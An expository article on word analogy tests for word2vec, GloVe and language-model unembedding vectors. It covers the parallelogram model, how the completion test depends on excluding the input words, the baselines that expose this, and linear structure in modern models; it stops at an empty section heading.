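# Word analogy tests on embeddings and linear structure in language model unembeddings

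## Word vectors, output vectors and the parallelogram

A word analogy test checks whether arithmetic on word vectors can complete an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". A word vector is a list of numbers that a program produces for each word in its vocabulary from a large body of text. A word keeps the same vector in every sentence, so some researchers call these vectors static embeddings. The tests became popular with word2vec, a fast method for producing word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the method and presented a set of 19,544 analogy questions to evaluate it. The paper also repeated a result from earlier work that has become the standard example. When the vector for "man" is subtracted from the vector for "king" and the vector for "woman" is added, the nearest word vector is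 the one for "queen".

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made a related claim about large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such a model has a vector for every word it can output. They reported that in the language model LLaMA-2, for a variety of concepts, the differences between the vectors of paired words (queen minus king, woman minus man) point in about the same direction. By then, critics had shown that word vectors can score well on the 2013 test for many reasons other than a shared direction. The two claims are about different vectors, and whether the criticism also applies to language models depends partly on that difference.

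### How skip-gram learns from neighbouring words

Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The simplest way to use this is to give each word a list of counts, one for every other word in the vocabulary, showing how often the two occur together. These lists are very long, noisy and mostly zeros (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020, *Parallelograms revisited*). Word2vec instead trains a small network to predict words, which gives each word a short list, typically of 50 to a few hundred numbers.

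Skip-gram, one version of word2vec, takes each word of a text and predicts the words around it. In the sentence "the old king spoke to the court", with "king" as the current word and a window of two words on either side, the training examples are the pairs (king, the), (king, old), (king, spoke) and (king, to). Mikolov and colleagues drew a random window width between one and ten for each word, so that close neighbours appeared in training more often than distant ones.

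Skip-gram in its basic form gives every word two vectors, an input vector *v* for when it is the current word and an output vector *v′* for when it is a candidate neighbour. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability that word *o* appears near word *c* as

p(o | c) = exp(v′ₒ · v_c) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · v_c)

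The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This conversion is called the softmax. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and changes them in small steps to raise the average log probability of the neighbours that occur in the text. Two words with mostly the same neighbours end up with similar input vectors, because both must have high dot products with the same output vectors. Training uses no analogies and no labels marking words as capital cities or plurals.

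The sum in the denominator runs over 10⁵ to 10⁷ words, which makes the full softmax too slow in practice. Mikolov and colleagues used two shortcuts. Hierarchical softmax arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and replaces one choice among all the words with a series of left-or-right choices, about log₂ of the vocabulary size. Negative sampling drops the normalised probability and instead trains the vectors to distinguish a true neighbour from randomly drawn words, 5 to 20 of them for small bodies of text and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. Under hierarchical softmax, the second set of vectors belongs to the branching points of the tree, so each word has only an input vector.

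To compare two trained vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Unlike ordinary distance, it does not depend on the vectors' lengths. In the common case where every word vector has length one, the word with the highest cosine similarity to a given point is also the nearest by ordinary distance, as Lee (2015) shows in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*.

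### The last step of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, *x*, its many layers compute a single vector λ(x), here called the context vector. The model also stores a vector γ(y) for each token *y* in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. (The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues studied has about 32,000 tokens.) The prediction is again a softmax over dot products:

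P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all tokens supplies the missing constant. That constant cancels when one compares two candidates:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

For any text, the model's preference between queen and king depends on the unembedding vectors only through their difference. The difference between two words' vectors is called an offset. If the offset from man to woman points in the same direction as the offset from king to queen, any change to the context vector that raises the probability of queen relative to king also raises that of woman relative to man. This is a good reason to study offsets here rather than individual vectors.

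Full-softmax skip-gram has exactly this form. If the text so far is a single word *c*, with its input vector as λ(x) and the output vectors as γ(y), the second formula becomes the first. Skip-gram looks up the context vector in a table with one row per word, while a language model computes it from all the preceding words and their order. Skip-gram also predicts words on both sides of the current word, not just the next one.

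An unembedding vector thus corresponds to an output vector of skip-gram. The first word2vec analogy results, however, concern input vectors, because Mikolov and colleagues trained those models with hierarchical softmax, which gives each word only an input vector. The older and newer findings therefore concern opposite sides of the dot product. This may matter little for skip-gram. Lee observes that with a symmetric window the distinction between a word and its context is arbitrary, because if crown is a neighbour of king then king is a neighbour of crown. A language model lacks this symmetry, because its dot product combines a fixed vector for a token with the result of a long computation on a whole passage.

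### Input embeddings and tying

Language models also have a third set of vectors, the input embeddings. The model looks up a token's input embedding before the first layer, and the layers then transform that vector step by step. Most authors use "embedding" for these input vectors, but Park and colleagues use it for the context vector, which the last layer produces.

The input table and the unembedding table have the same shape, one vector per token, so a model can use a single table for both, which is called weight tying. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), Press and Wolf recommended weight tying after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models. It also saves memory, especially in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two tables make up over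 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 and the Gemma models tie their tables. Weight tying is less common in larger models, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as models that keep the tables separate.

In a tied model, any finding about unembedding offsets also applies to the input embeddings, because both use the same table. Press and Wolf found that this shared table develops more like the output table of an untied model than like its input table. Lopardo and colleagues found the same pattern and attribute it to gradients from the output side, which dominate early in training. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the vectors of a tied model as mainly output vectors. In an untied model, parallel offsets in one table do not guarantee parallel offsets in the other, so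 one has to measure both.

### The parallelogram model of analogy

The arithmetic itself is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed it as a theory of how people solve analogies. They assumed that a person's concepts correspond to points in a space, with similar concepts close together. To state that A is to B as C is to D is then to state that the step from A to B has the same direction and the same length as the step from C to D. The ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point

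I = C + B − A

and the closer an available answer is to I, by ordinary distance, the more often people should choose it. The four points A, B, I and C form a parallelogram, hence the name of the model. The authors illustrated it with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, where "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" lands exactly on aunt.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested the parallelogram model on a space that nobody had designed with analogies in mind. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how dissimilar 30 mammals were, pair by pair, and had used the ratings to place the animals in three dimensions. Thirty-five students solved 30 analogies such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to choose from (here chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep; cow came first). The animal nearest to the ideal point, which completes the parallelogram, received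 70.9% of the first choices, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, they paired different analogies that had nearly the same ideal point, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" The model predicts the same pattern of answers for both analogies in a pair, and they report that the results supported this prediction.

Few psychologists adopted the parallelogram model until word2vec revived it. Peterson and colleagues found that it does not adequately explain how people form even simple analogies. Their result concerns human judgement, so it does not settle whether the vectors in a computer model have parallel offsets.

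The test that came with word2vec, here called the completion test, keeps the 1973 formula but changes how the question is answered. For "a is to b as c is to what?" the program computes b − a + c and searches the whole vocabulary, often hundreds of thousands of words, for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the expected word. The search also skips the three words in the question, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mention in passing. High scores on the test depend heavily on this rule, called input exclusion here.

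### Nearest word, parallel offsets, equal offsets

The claim that word vectors "solve analogies" can mean three things. The first is that the nearest word to b − a + c is the right one, which is what the completion test measures. The second is that the offsets b − a and d − c are parallel, meaning that they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Park and colleagues make a claim of this sort about unembedding vectors. The third is that the offsets are equal in both direction and length, as the 1973 model requires. Equal offsets are also parallel, and they put the expected word exactly on the computed point. Neither of the two weaker claims implies the other, as a two-dimensional example can show.

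Let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 2), king (4, 1) and queen (4, 3.5). Woman minus man is (0, 1) and queen minus king is (0, 2.5). Both offsets point straight up, so they are exactly parallel, but the second is two and a half times as long. The completion formula gives

king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 2)

| Word | Vector | Distance to (4, 2) | Cosine with (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 1) | 1.00 | 0.976 |
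| queen | (4, 3.5) | 1.50 | 0.968 |
| man | (1, 1) | 3.16 | 0.949 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 3.00 | 0.800 |

By either measure, the nearest word is king. A program that applied the formula literally would answer that man is to woman as king is to king. Input exclusion removes king, man and woman from the search, which leaves queen as the only possible answer in this four-word vocabulary.

The formula fails because it moves only one step from king, where a step is the distance between man and woman. If queen lies *t* steps from king in the same direction, the computed point is one step from king and |t − 1| steps from queen, so king is the closer word whenever *t* is greater than 2. Using cosine instead of distance raises the threshold to 2.25 in this layout but does not remove it. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains the use of cosine by the idea that an offset's direction, not its exact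 length, encodes the relation. But the completion test measures the cosine between a word and the computed point, as seen from the origin, rather than between the two offsets, and the offset's length still affects where the computed point falls. The same error occurs with real vectors. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, stopped excluding the input words, the search returned the third word of the question, the one in king's position, 93% of the time.

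With a small change, the example also shows the reverse case, a right answer without parallel offsets. Many analogy programs first rescale every word vector to length one, as Lee does. After rescaling, the four words keep their directions from the origin, but the two offsets differ in direction by about 27 degrees. The result of the arithmetic is still closest to queen, with a cosine of 0.985 against 0.971 for man and 0.956 for king, even with no words excluded.

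## How well vector arithmetic completes analogies

The first completion scores came from a language model, not from word2vec. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, keeps a running summary in a hidden layer and predicts the next word. Their paper is the source of the king and queen example and of a test made up mainly of grammatical analogies. Mikolov and colleagues later tried 640-number vectors from a network of this kind on that test and got 35% right. The network had an 82,000-word vocabulary, so random guessing would score close to zero. Its word vectors feed directly into the hidden layer, so they are input embeddings, not unembedding vectors.

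### The Google analogy set

The set of 19,544 questions released with word2vec, here called the Google analogy set, is broader. It has 8,869 semantic questions and 10,675 syntactic ones. The nine syntactic types include plurals, past tenses, comparatives and adverbs (apparent, apparently). The five semantic types are capitals of well-known countries, capitals of all countries, currencies, American cities with their states, and male-female pairs such as brother and sister. The first four are about geography, and the king and queen example belongs to the fifth.

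Mikolov and colleagues wrote a list of word pairs by hand for each question type, then joined pairs into questions. They made about 2,500 questions, more than a quarter of the semantic half, from 68 cities and their states. The questions are far from independent because they reuse the same pairs, so a model with a poor vector for one state will miss dozens of questions.

Even a synonym of the expected word counts as an error. The table lists the scores of several kinds of vectors on the full set. CBOW, the other version of word2vec, predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it.

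| Vectors | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 15.5% | 53.1% | 36.1% |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0% | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| Feed-forward network | 100 | 6 billion | 34.2% | 64.5% | 50.8% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

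The rows differ in training text and vector length as well as method. A fairer comparison gave all three models 640 numbers per word and the same 320 million words of text. Skip-gram answered 55% of the semantic questions correctly, CBOW 24% and the recurrent network 9%. On the syntactic questions, CBOW scored 64%, skip-gram 59% and the recurrent network 36%. The choice of training task made more difference on the semantic questions, which test facts about the world.

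More text and longer vectors both help, but they help most when combined. On questions restricted to the 30,000 most frequent words, CBOW scored 13.4% with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of text. Lengthening the vectors to 600 numbers raised this to 24.0%, increasing the text to 783 million words raised it to 23.2%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%. Mikolov and colleagues also raised the accuracy of their best models by about ten percentage points by averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one. This would make sense if each offset contains a part shared across pairs and a part specific to its pair, since averaging cancels much of the specific part.

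Some wrong answers are closely related to the third word of the question but don't complete the analogy. A skip-gram model completed "big is to bigger as small is to" with "larger", "copper is to Cu as uranium is to" with "plutonium", and "Berlusconi is to Silvio as Putin is to" with "Medvedev".

The second word2vec paper replaced hierarchical softmax with negative sampling. Its 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, trained on a billion words of news, scored between 59% and 61%. Hierarchical softmax scored 47% on the same text, or 55% when training randomly skipped many occurrences of very frequent words. Mikolov and colleagues also wrote 3,218 questions about phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", and a model trained on 33 billion words scored 72% on them.

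In the same paper they considered whether skip-gram suits linear arithmetic because the model is nearly linear. They replied that the vectors of recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve a great deal with more training data, and suggested that non-linear models also tend towards a linear structure. If so, the finding would matter for today's language models, which are non-linear too. But the recurrent scores in the first paper support this only loosely, because the amount of text was fixed at 320 million words. The scores rose from 12.7% to 24.6% as the vectors grew from 80 to 640 numbers.

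### GloVe, sparse counts and a multiplicative rule

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) introduced in *GloVe*, predicts no words at all. It starts from a table of counts, with X_ij the number of times words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and looks for vectors that minimise

Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

Here each word has two vectors, *w* as a word and *w̃* as a neighbour. The *b* terms are adjustable constants for each word, and the weight *f* keeps pairs with few or no co-occurrences from dominating the sum. The method fits the dot product of two words' vectors to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. Each published GloVe vector is the sum of a word's two vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe vectors reached 75% on completion questions, about ten points more than the best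 word2vec score in the table.

GloVe still compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, tried the arithmetic without compression. They gave each word a very long, mostly empty list with one entry for each possible neighbour. Each entry was the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the log of how many times more often they co-occur than chance predicts. PMI also appears in explanations of why the arithmetic works.

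They first rewrote the completion formula. Suppose all word vectors have length one. For a candidate *d*, the cosine with the computed point is

cos(d, b − a + c) = [cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)] / ‖b − a + c‖

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest. Searching for the word nearest to king − man + woman is therefore the same as searching for a word that is similar to king and woman and dissimilar to man, which doesn't require calculating an offset.

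The rewritten formula also exposes a weakness. In a sum, the largest term can decide the outcome, and the similarity to king is usually much larger than the other two. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying instead, a rule known as 3CosMul:

score(d) = cos(d, b) · cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The rule also requires similarities that are never negative. Count vectors without negative entries meet this requirement, but for dense vectors the cosines are first rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum of log similarities, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as much as one from 0.6 to 0.9.

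With invented similarities for "man is to woman as king is to what?", the two rules can disagree:

| Candidate | Similarity to woman | Similarity to king | Similarity to man | Sum rule | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prince | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| queen | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Prince scores highest under the sum rule because it is so close to king. Under 3CosMul, queen scores highest because it is closer to woman than to man, and 3CosMul gives this small difference more weight. The errors quoted above, such as "plutonium" for the symbol of uranium, look like cases where one large similarity outweighed the others.

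With 3CosMul, Levy and Goldberg recovered about as many analogies from sparse count vectors as from neural ones. Completing analogies therefore requires neither a neural network nor compression, and whatever makes it work must already be present in the co-occurrence counts. But a good 3CosMul score is weaker evidence of parallel offsets than a good score under the original rule, because maximizing a product of similarities is not the same as finding the word nearest to a single point b − a + c.

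### BATS and the choice of relations

A score on the Google set is an average over the relations its makers happened to choose. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which gives every relation the same weight. Its 99,200 questions cover 40 relations, ten in each of four types. Inflectional relations change a word's grammatical form (car to cars), and derivational relations make a new word from an old one (home to homeless). Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, again including capitals, and lexical relations hold between word meanings, such as synonyms, opposites, and wholes and their parts. Park and colleagues later drew on BATS for the word pairs in their LLaMA-2 study.

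Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's accuracy fell below 30% on BATS. They conclude that whether linear structure appears at all depends on the model, the test set and the linguistic feature. Consistent with this, accuracy varied by relation type. It was highest for inflection and low for most derivational and lexical relations. Among encyclopedic relations, it was good for capitals and poor for others. The Google set contains many inflection and capital-city questions, which explains much of the difference in scores.

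Vector arithmetic was bound to fail on some lexical relations, because no single direction can represent a relation that holds equally well both ways. Buy is the opposite of sell and sell is the opposite of buy, but the offset from buy to sell points in exactly the opposite direction to the offset from sell to buy. Synonyms have the same problem. They also tend to come in groups, so a question may have several good answers when the test expects only one. A directed relation such as country to capital has neither problem.

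A low score also does not prove that the vectors lack the information. In a follow-up, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) averaged over many example pairs and then combined cosine similarity with an estimate of how well a candidate fits the expected class of words. For "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", this means looking for a word that is close to Japan and also resembles the known capitals. Accuracy improved by up to 30% for some vectors and relations. The vectors thus encode relations that the offset from a single pair does not reveal, but this does not support the claim that offsets are parallel.

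### The answers people give and the answers they prefer

All these tests allow only one correct answer per question, fixed in advance. Peterson and colleagues instead collected answers from 486 people to more than 800 questions drawn from psychology and computer science, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" Each question received about 30 responses, and on average the most popular answer made up only about half of them.

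Three rules then ranked every word in the vocabulary, using 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on Google News and 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The parallelogram rule ranked words by cosine similarity to *b* − *a* + *c*. The second rule used only similarity to the third word, *c*. The third rule, taken from earlier psychological work, ranked words by closeness to *c* if *a* was closer to *b* than to *c*, and by closeness to *b* otherwise.

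Similarity to *c* alone did slightly better than the parallelogram, even though it ignores the relation that the analogy is meant to continue. Among the human answers that the two rules ranked differently, similarity gave the better rank to 53.92% with word2vec and 56.76% with GloVe, and the advantage was statistically reliable. For the most popular answer to each question, the parallelogram did slightly better, but that difference could be due to chance.

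People who are rushed or confused may say a word close to the last one they read. To reduce this effect, Peterson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants rated how similar two relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the ratings of 6,200 combinations of word pairs with the cosine between the two offsets, which measures how parallel the offsets are. How well the ratings and cosines agreed depended heavily on the relation. Agreement was best for "case relations", such as farmer to tractor, and absent for similarity, contrast and "non-attribute" pairs such as harmony and discordant. Differences in how much the raters agreed with one another did not explain this pattern. Two of the three failures, similarity and contrast, include the synonyms and opposites that a single direction cannot capture.

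Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, proposed an interpretation of these results that is more favourable to the parallelogram theory, in which people may be poor at producing analogies but still recognise a good one. They gave 846 of the earlier questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and sampled 40 answers per model and question. They then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 analogies completed by either humans or models. The raters judged how similar the second relation was to the first, again from 1 to 7.

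On average, the raters slightly preferred the models' answers. GPT-5-mini had the largest advantage, 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, and one model, Qwen3-32B, had no significant advantage. The difference came from a long tail of weak human answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers from each side, no model was significantly ahead, and two were behind.

The parallelogram helped predict the ratings. For each question, Liu and colleagues measured how much more parallel the offsets were in GloVe with the models' answers than with the human ones. The larger this difference, the more the raters preferred the models' answers, with a standardised coefficient of 0.205. Closeness to *c* had a small negative coefficient, −0.097. Less common words also earned higher ratings, but the effect of parallel offsets remained after allowing for word frequency, and when only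 the most frequent answers were compared.

These effects are modest. Across individual analogies, the correlation between ratings and the cosine of the two offsets was 0.19, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in ratings. How closely an analogy fits a parallelogram therefore plays some part in how people judge it, but other factors matter more.

Similarity to *c* again gave a better average rank than the parallelogram to the words that people and models produced. Liu and colleagues point out that this average is misleading, because the worst 1% of the human answers accounts for half of the parallelogram's average rank, and it hardly matters whether a rule ranks a missed answer 5,000th or 50,000th. The parallelogram retrieved more human answers near the top of the list, up to rank 33. Its first guess matched a human answer only 4.8% of the time, far below the GloVe score on Google-type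 questions. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a rule has one first guess and people give many different answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether vector arithmetic would do better in a more regular space. They trained a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors on 123,454 analogies to bring b − a + c closer to the fourth word, excluding every word pair that occurred in the human or model answers. The first guess then matched 9.8% of human answers, and the correlation between ratings and the cosine of the offsets rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Since the transformation was not trained on the tested word pairs, it must have learned something general about the relations. The improvement also means that the original GloVe vectors had less parallelogram structure than co-occurrence data can support.

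### Vectors from inside modern models

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models give better-rated analogies because their own vectors form better parallelograms, using the four models whose internal vectors they could read. At every fourth layer, they took the vector that the model updates from layer to layer for each word, and computed the cosine between offsets as they had for GloVe. The standardised coefficient for predicting human ratings was 0.193 with GloVe. With the vectors of words presented alone, it was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three models. Presenting the words inside the analogy weakened the predictions further.

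A language model can therefore solve analogies well even when the cosines between its internal offsets poorly predict which analogies people find good. The models' skill at analogies does not seem to rest on visible parallelograms in these vectors. This finding does not contradict Park and colleagues, who studied the unembedding table and measured angles differently.

Completion tests on modern models can look very successful when the items are whole sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built 29,645 sentences on the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as subject and object and five verbs. A typical question of theirs asks whether

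(the lawyer will help the student) − (the actor will help the student) + (the actor will see the chef)

is closest to "the lawyer will see the chef". They wrote 44,468 such questions, each changing the subject or the object, and ranked all the sentences as possible answers. Because of the criticism of the word tests, they did not exclude the three sentences in the question.

Zhang and McCoy took sentence embeddings from three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. For the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, they used the final-layer vector at the full stop, which is the context vector for the sentence. They also tested small recurrent networks they had trained to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. The vector for a sequence is the network's hidden state after processing it. An example question, shortened to three symbols per sequence, is (2 1 7) − (3 1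 0) + (3 5 0) = (2 5 7). For these networks, the nearest vector was the right one 99.2% of the time, again with no inputs excluded.

Zhang and McCoy explain the result with an older idea about how a vector can store a structure. Each word is a filler, with a vector *f*, and each position in the sentence is a role, with a vector *r*. Multiplying every entry of *f* by every entry of *r* gives a table of numbers, written f rᵀ, that records which word stands in which position. The vector for the whole sentence is then approximately

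h = W · vec(f_subject r₁ᵀ + f_verb r₂ᵀ + f_object r₃ᵀ) + b

where vec writes the table out as one long list, and *W* and *b* are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector. If two sentences differ only in their subject, everything else cancels in the subtraction:

h(lawyer …) − h(actor …) = W · vec((f_lawyer − f_actor) r₁ᵀ)

The offset does not depend on the verb or the object, so the theory predicts that it is the same in every sentence. This would explain why the test can succeed even when the inputs are not excluded as answers.

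Fitted to the sentence vectors, the formula accounted for 90% to 94% of their variance in the embedding models and 64% to 74% in the language models. In the embedding model ModernBERT, offsets for the same change of subject had an average pairwise cosine of 0.89. Zhang and McCoy computed artificial offsets from the fitted formula alone, without running the model on the two sentences that normally supply the offset. These completed the analogies at least as accurately as the real offsets.

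Still, a sentence analogy of this kind requires much less than a word analogy. Replacing "actor" with "lawyer" is the same substitution each time, so a model can pass by storing the subject separately from the rest of the sentence, without representing any relation between actors and lawyers. In "man is to woman as king is to queen", by contrast, all four words are different, and the offsets can agree only if the two pairs share something about gender. The sentence results show that context vectors combine the parts of a simple sentence nearly additively, but they don't show whether the unembedding vectors of king and queen differ in the same direction as those of man and woman.

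## What the completion test rewards: baselines and excluded words

The completion test can count an answer as correct even when the offset pointed the wrong way. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space "banana" lies at (10, 0) and "bananas" at (10, 1), while "dog" lies at (3, 8) and "dogs" at (3, 7). For "dog is to dogs as banana is to what?" the arithmetic gives

dogs − dog + banana = (3, 7) − (3, 8) + (10, 0) = (10, −1)

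The offset from dog to dogs is (0, −1) and the offset from banana to bananas is (0, 1), so they point in opposite directions. The nearest word to the computed point is banana, with a cosine of 0.995, but the test excludes it because it is an input word. Bananas comes next with 0.980, so the test counts the answer as correct. Real word vectors lie further apart than these, but the same thing can happen whenever the expected word is the closest remaining neighbour of the third word.

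### Answering without the offset

To find out how often this happens, Linzen kept the questions and changed the formula. Each of his baselines excludes the three question words, as the standard method does, but searches around a different point.

| Method | Point searched for "a is to b as c is to what?" |
|---|---|
| Standard | c + (b − a) |
| Nearest neighbour | c |
| Ignore *a* | c + b |
| Opposite offset | c − (b − a) |

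He also reversed the questions, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" Reversal flips the sign of both offsets and leaves the angle between them unchanged. If the test measured only how consistent the offsets are, the scores should stay the same.

Linzen ran these methods on the Google analogy set with three sets of skip-gram vectors, which differed in how many words on either side counted as neighbours during training. He reports the standard method's overall score and its lead over two of the baselines. Subtracting each lead from the overall score gives that baseline's score.

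| Window (words on each side) | Standard | Ignore *a* | Nearest neighbour of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With the five-word and ten-word windows, more than half of the standard score could be reached without subtracting *a*. But the "ignore *a*" baseline still uses some information about the relation. In "Athens is to Greece as Abuja is to what?", a word close to both Greece and Abuja is likely to be an African country, and Nigeria is an obvious candidate. The vectors with the two-word window gave the best evidence of consistent offsets because they had the largest lead over the baselines, even though their standard score was the lowest.

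The averages hide large differences between relations. With the five-word window, the standard method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of *c* was the right answer 70% of the time, and adding the opposite offset still gave 45%. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that the standard method beat the nearest neighbour by only about ten points for plurals. But for superlatives such as bad and worst, the baselines did poorly and the offset was necessary.

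Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. Accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, which is understandable because a state has many cities. The drop from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals is harder to explain that way, because each country in that list has one capital. Across relations, the change in the standard score had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour score. Whether a question is easy therefore depends a good deal on which words surround the third word.

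The offset is still useful, since the standard method beat the baselines on every relation. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, measured its contribution on 152,251 questions pooled from four test sets, including the Google set and BATS. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the expected word's rank, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and tenth 0.1. Their baseline ranked the expected word by its similarity to *b* and by its similarity to *c*, and kept the better of the two ranks. This baseline is generous, because choosing the better rank requires knowing the answer.

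| Relation type | Mean gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Named entities, such as countries and capitals | 0.420 |
| Inflection | 0.345 |
| Derivation | 0.106 |
| Other relations between word meanings | 0.000 |

The zero in the last row is an average over 95 relations, and the male-female relations among them showed large gains. The king and queen example is therefore from one of the few kinds of meaning relation where the arithmetic clearly helps. Among the inflections, verbs and adjectives gained more than nouns. But a small gain does not prove that the offsets are inconsistent. In Finley and colleagues' vectors, dog and dogs were each other's nearest neighbours, as were horse and horses, so the baseline was already perfect and no offset could improve on it.

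### Closeness between the words

Rogers and colleagues examined the same dependence by sorting the BATS questions according to how similar the third word was to the expected answer. They used published 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors and the standard method.

| Cosine between *c* and the expected word | GloVe accuracy | Word2vec accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
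| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Accuracy also falls as *c* ranks lower among the expected word's neighbours. In GloVe, it was 53.3% when *c* was among the ten nearest neighbours of the expected word. It was 6.5% when 90 or more words were closer to it than *c*, as happened in about two-fifths of the questions. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the score mostly reflects whether a model happens to place words close together for the relations the test makers chose. No model can do this for every relation, since a word takes part in hundreds of them.

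This conclusion is a little stronger than the table supports. The table pools all 40 relations, and inflected forms such as "follow" and "follows" are both close together and grammatically regular. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from regular relations having more consistent offsets rather than from closeness.

Another of their examples avoids this problem by keeping the third word ("marry") and the intended answer ("remarry") fixed and changing only the example pair. Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" never varies, any difference in the result must come from the offset.

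| Example pair | Word returned | Its cosine | Cosine of "remarry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell, retell | betrothed | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| appear, reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| invest, reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| arrange, rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| apply, reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Of the ten pairs listed, only apply and reapply led to the right word. The prefix "re-" has about as regular a meaning as any in English, yet its offsets differ enough to change the answer. Many of the misses were narrow, though, and the computed point had a cosine of roughly 0.5 with remarry for nearly every example pair. That could be because the offsets share part of their direction or just because remarry is near marry, so the example can't show how parallel the offsets are.

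Rogers and colleagues doubt that cleaner text would remove the irregularity. They point out that "again" need not appear equally often with every "re-" verb, and that people also treat some instances of a relation as more typical than others. "Queen" is also the name of a rock band, which adds contexts unrelated to gender to the word's vector.

### Allowing the question words as answers

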